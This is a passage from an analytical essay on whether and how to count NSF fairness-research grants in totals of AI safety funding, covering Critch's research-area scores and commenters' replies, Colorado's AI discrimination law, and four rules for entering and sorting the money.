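Critch called the scores "entirely subjective". They are still unusual, because most narrow totals include preference learning and leave fairness out.

Preference learning scores so low because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to build products that people want and advertisements that they click on. Critch accepted that it helps with alignment, meaning getting one AI system to do what one person or institution wants, but thought the hardest risks would come from interactions among many systems and institutions. Critch also thought that progress on alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties about them.

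Paul Christiano, who was lead author on a 2017 paper about training AI systems from human preferences, disagreed in the comments. He argued that if developers can better control what their systems are trying to do, the systems are less likely to do things that nobody wants. Much of the disagreement was about how companies decide when to release a product. If a company always releases an agent once it behaves acceptably in 99 percent of tests, a better training method gives the public an equally risky agent sooner. Critch thought this was roughly right. Christiano expected companies to weigh reliability against other qualities such as speed, in which case a better method would also make the released agent somewhat safer.

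For fairness, Critch gave four reasons to expect a benefit:

- Researchers get practice at encoding a value that serves a whole society and that most people could accept.
- They become more aware of the social setting in which people will use their inventions.
- Concern about fairness may work against concentrated power. Critch considers it unfair to put all of humanity at risk without giving everyone a say.
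- Fairness research can show that public demands on AI are achievable, which makes AI easier to govern.

None of these reasons depends on methods that fairness research shares with RLHF. Critch's scores don't clearly suggest that fairness research would be more valuable if it were more like preference learning. Critch lists Kleinberg and colleagues' proof about risk scores among the fairness papers with high value for existential safety, though it contributes nothing to training chatbots. Someone who counts fairness grants because of shared methods would choose different grants from someone who counts them for Critch's reasons, so a compiler can't simply combine the two arguments.

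Using the scores as weights would also be a mistake. Weighting fairness at 0.6 would add $9.6 million to a total, but the same compiler would have to weight preference learning at 0.1, which would remove most of the money for RLHF research. The scores also subtract expected harm from expected benefit, which a spending total can't sensibly reflect. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason and decide, gets a 3 partly because Critch thought people could misuse the results.

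### Making a demand enforceable

Critch put most weight on the last of the four reasons. Critch uses the term "governance demand" for social or political pressure on AI developers to produce or avoid some effect on society, such as a demand that AI should be fair or that it should not cause human extinction. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Researchers anticipate a demand.
2. They publish methods that meet it, at least in part.
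3. Companies then find it harder to argue that nobody could comply.
4. Lawmakers or professional bodies turn the demand into a rule.

The time between the first and last steps matters because a company can much more plausibly call a demand unrealistic if the necessary methods are ten years away than if they are one year away or already exist. Critch added that researchers must not exaggerate how well their methods work.

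A first rule could also make later ones easier to pass. Critch admired the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, despite its flaws, because lawmakers could now amend it without first arguing about whether to regulate technology companies' use of data at all. If fairness rules worked the same way, a grant to study loan models could eventually help governments oversee far more capable systems, even if none of the research methods applied to those systems.

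Rohin Shah, who summarized alignment research in a widely read newsletter, replied that meeting such demands takes the kind of work that Critch had scored at 1. Most demands are for systems to have some property, usually a vaguely worded one such as being "fair". Developers first have to decide which behavior counts as fair. They then need a training signal that rewards this behavior. Shah calls this the specification problem, and preference learning is one of the main ways to solve it. Finally, they need robustness research to make sure the system stays fair in situations that did not come up in training.

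Shah's answer is convincing but limited. If fairness scores a 6 because it meets a public demand, the methods needed to meet that demand should score more than a 1. Critch could still say that companies will pay for those methods anyway because their products need them. That is a reason for a government not to fund the work, but it doesn't affect a spending total, which only covers what the government did fund. Shah's argument also favors grants that try to make fairness hold in general-purpose models, where specification and robustness are both difficult, over grants for a loan model whose threshold a lender can simply change.

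Two other commenters questioned the mechanism. Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical equipment company, observed that regulators already require such companies to document every step of development, and can keep a product off the market if the process was poor. Governments could apply the same system to powerful AI without any new research on fairness. Daniel Filan worried that many demands for regulation are unjust or ineffective, such as calls for rules that protect established companies from new competitors, and that research would not help if it made bad rules easier to enforce.

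### What has happened to fairness rules since

Critch was writing about demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years, so it is too early for a final test. But the first six years offer some evidence, and Colorado is the most useful case.

In 2024 Colorado enacted a law requiring AI developers to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. This is roughly what Critch's mechanism predicts, since researchers had already spent years developing ways to measure and reduce bias. But the state repealed the law on May 14, 2026, and replaced it with one that applies from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026).

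People disagree about whether this was a defeat. The business news site PYMNTS, in *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026), describes the new law as shifting the focus from the technology to its real-world effects. The federal government was hostile to the old law. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported on a federal proposal that singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

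This episode shows a gap in the mechanism, because research can be used to rebut a company's claim that fairness is technically impossible but not a government's objection to the goal. From 2025, the strongest federal opposition was to the goal, and NSF's grant terminations put fairness research itself at risk.

Objections about feasibility also persist. In October 2026, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that some provisions of Colorado's draft rules for the new law were "operationally infeasible". The Chamber asked the state to wait at least 12 months after publishing the final rules before applying them, or at least to phase them in, and named meaningful human review as one of the obligations with the highest impact. Critch expected companies to make such arguments. But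 companies need trained staff and time to review decisions properly, and a better fairness metric would not provide them.

Modest evidence supports the idea that one rule makes the next one easier. Colorado's draft rules cover both its law on automated decisions and a second law on chatbot safety, so the same officials now regulate both. In July 2026, AI Law Tracker, a website that monitors state legislation, listed an Illinois law on AI in employment that had been in effect since January. It also listed New York's RAISE Act, which covers the safety of the most advanced models and takes effect in January 2027.

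An employment law in one state and a frontier AI law in another do not show that employment laws lead to frontier AI laws. Stronger evidence would be lawmakers borrowing audit procedures or definitions from fairness rules when they wrote rules for advanced models. Without such evidence, concern over advanced AI is about as likely to have produced the frontier AI laws on its own.

The Colorado case also shows why this mechanism would be a bad basis for a weight. A grant to develop bias audits would have counted for more in 2024, when the state enacted its law, than in 2026, when the state repealed it. The total would have changed even though the researchers had spent the same money on the same work.

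### Four ways to enter $16 million

The estimated $16 million a year for NSF's fairness research can go into a total in four ways. The table applies each to the 2023 narrow totals of about $11 million for academic research and $145 million for all funders.

| Rule | Fairness money added | Academic research | All funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count none | $0 | $11 million | $145 million |
| Weight at 0.2 | $3.2 million | $14.2 million (+29%) | $148.2 million (+2%) |
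| Count all | $16 million | $27 million (+145%) | $161 million (+11%) |
| Report separately | $0 | $11 million, with $16 million on its own line | $145 million, with $16 million on its own line |

Counting no fairness grants suits someone who wants to know how neglected the risks from advanced AI are. It follows 80,000 Hours' practice of counting direct effort, and the total doesn't change when a government changes its policy on discrimination research. But it misses fairness grants that pay for work on reward models or interpretability, unless the compiler reads every award and moves those grants to another category.

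Counting all fairness grants makes sense when the question is how much public money goes to making AI trustworthy, or to preventing any kind of harm from AI. A legislator comparing that spending with the money for making AI more capable would probably want this total. The compiler would also have to include privacy and robustness grants, and choose a title that nobody could take to mean spending on research into losing control of AI.

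Weighting comes closest to the middle view, but nobody spent the $3.2 million it produces, so a reader could not find that sum in NSF's accounts. If the figure fell to $1.6 million the next year, the agency might have halved its fairness budget, or the compiler might have lowered the weight from 0.2 to 0.1. A weight of 0.2 could also mean that every grant is one-fifth relevant, or that one grant in five is fully relevant and the others are irrelevant. These ambiguities make a weighted total a poor choice for a published statistic. A weighted estimate, preferably with a range, is reasonable for a funder deciding where the next dollar would help most, because the funder has to make such guesses anyway.

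With a separate line, readers can apply their own weights. A reader who accepts a 98 percent discount would add $320,000, and one who takes Critch's score literally would add $9.6 million. If a better count of NSF's awards showed that fairness research received $8 million, the compiler could correct that line without changing the rest. This rule suits any total used by people with different views, including official statistics. The compiler must still decide which grants belong on the line, and a journalist in a hurry may still add the two figures together or leave one out.

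### Sorting by abstract or by results

All four rules treat all fairness money the same way. A compiler could instead judge each award separately, and four awards from the NSF-Amazon program's 2022 round show how much that might matter. The judgments in the last column are illustrative and based on the project descriptions.

| Award | NSF amount | Weighted at 0.2 | Judged by its description |
|---|---|---|---|
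| Chen and Procaccia, fairness based on people's preferences | $560,000 | $112,000 | $560,000 (in full, as preference research) |
| Boddeti, removing group information from face encodings | $332,000 | $66,000 | $166,000 (half, as a method that partly transfers) |
| Yang, fairness metrics that do not depend on a threshold | $500,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Rudin, treatment choices that doctors can inspect | $625,000 | $125,000 | $625,000 (in full, as interpretability) |
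| Total | $2,017,000 | $403,000 | $1,351,000 |

Weighting each grant by its description, instead of applying a flat weight, more than triples the result. These four awards are not typical, and a stricter compiler might give Chen and Procaccia's project a weight of zero because it concerns decisions about refugees. But the flat weight is wrong for every row in the table, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

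NSF publishes an abstract for each award at about the time it makes the award, so a compiler can sort a year's grants without waiting for results. The Federation of American Scientists' search returned roughly 1,000 awards a year, and reading their abstracts at five minutes each would take about 83 hours.

The main weakness of counting from abstracts is that researchers write them to win money. Applicants had a reason to stress fairness when NSF asked for fairness projects, and they have had a reason to avoid the word since the 2025 terminations. If researchers now describe bias projects as work on "reliability across populations", the count will show fairness money falling and robustness money rising even though the research is the same. Readers also can't tell from an abstract what a project will turn into. The award that Chakraborty and colleagues credit in their paper on RLHF probably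 began as a project on graduate admissions.

Sorting awards by what they produced would catch that paper but take much longer. If each award led to 20 papers and a reader needed 15 minutes per paper, checking one year's NSF fairness awards, of which there are perhaps 20, would take about 100 hours. But any award might have led to an alignment paper, so a fair comparison would have to include all 1,000, which would take about 5,000 hours. A language model could do most of the first pass, as one did for the count of conference papers, but people would still have to check the doubtful cases.

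The compiler would then have to decide how much of an award to count. If the admissions project received $625,000 from NSF and one of its 20 papers was about alignment, the compiler could count the whole $625,000 or a twentieth of it, $31,250. The twentieth is easier to defend, but it assumes every paper cost the same.

Counting grants by their results also creates a timing problem. Chakraborty and colleagues published in 2024, two years after NSF announced the awards. A results-based total for 2022 would have been too low at first and then risen as papers came out, and recent years would always look worse than earlier ones.

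Hindsight can also distort the figures, and more labor would not fix this. NSF did not set out to support research on chatbots when it funded a project on admissions. If a compiler credits the agency with alignment spending because the researchers later took up a topic that had become important, NSF's past decisions will look more farsighted than they were. The distortion is worse if the compiler searches fairness awards for results that happened to bear on safety but counts every award from a safety program without checking its results. Such a search can only raise the total. The compiler would need to check the safety awards too, since some of them may have produced papers that mostly made models more capable.

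Sorting grants by their results would leave out an alignment grant that failed completely, even though the government had spent the money. That method suits a review of whether a finished program was worth its cost. For an annual total of government spending, it is better to sort grants by their abstracts. Ideally, a second person would also read the abstracts, and the reasons for each decision would be published so that others could reclassify awards if they disagreed.
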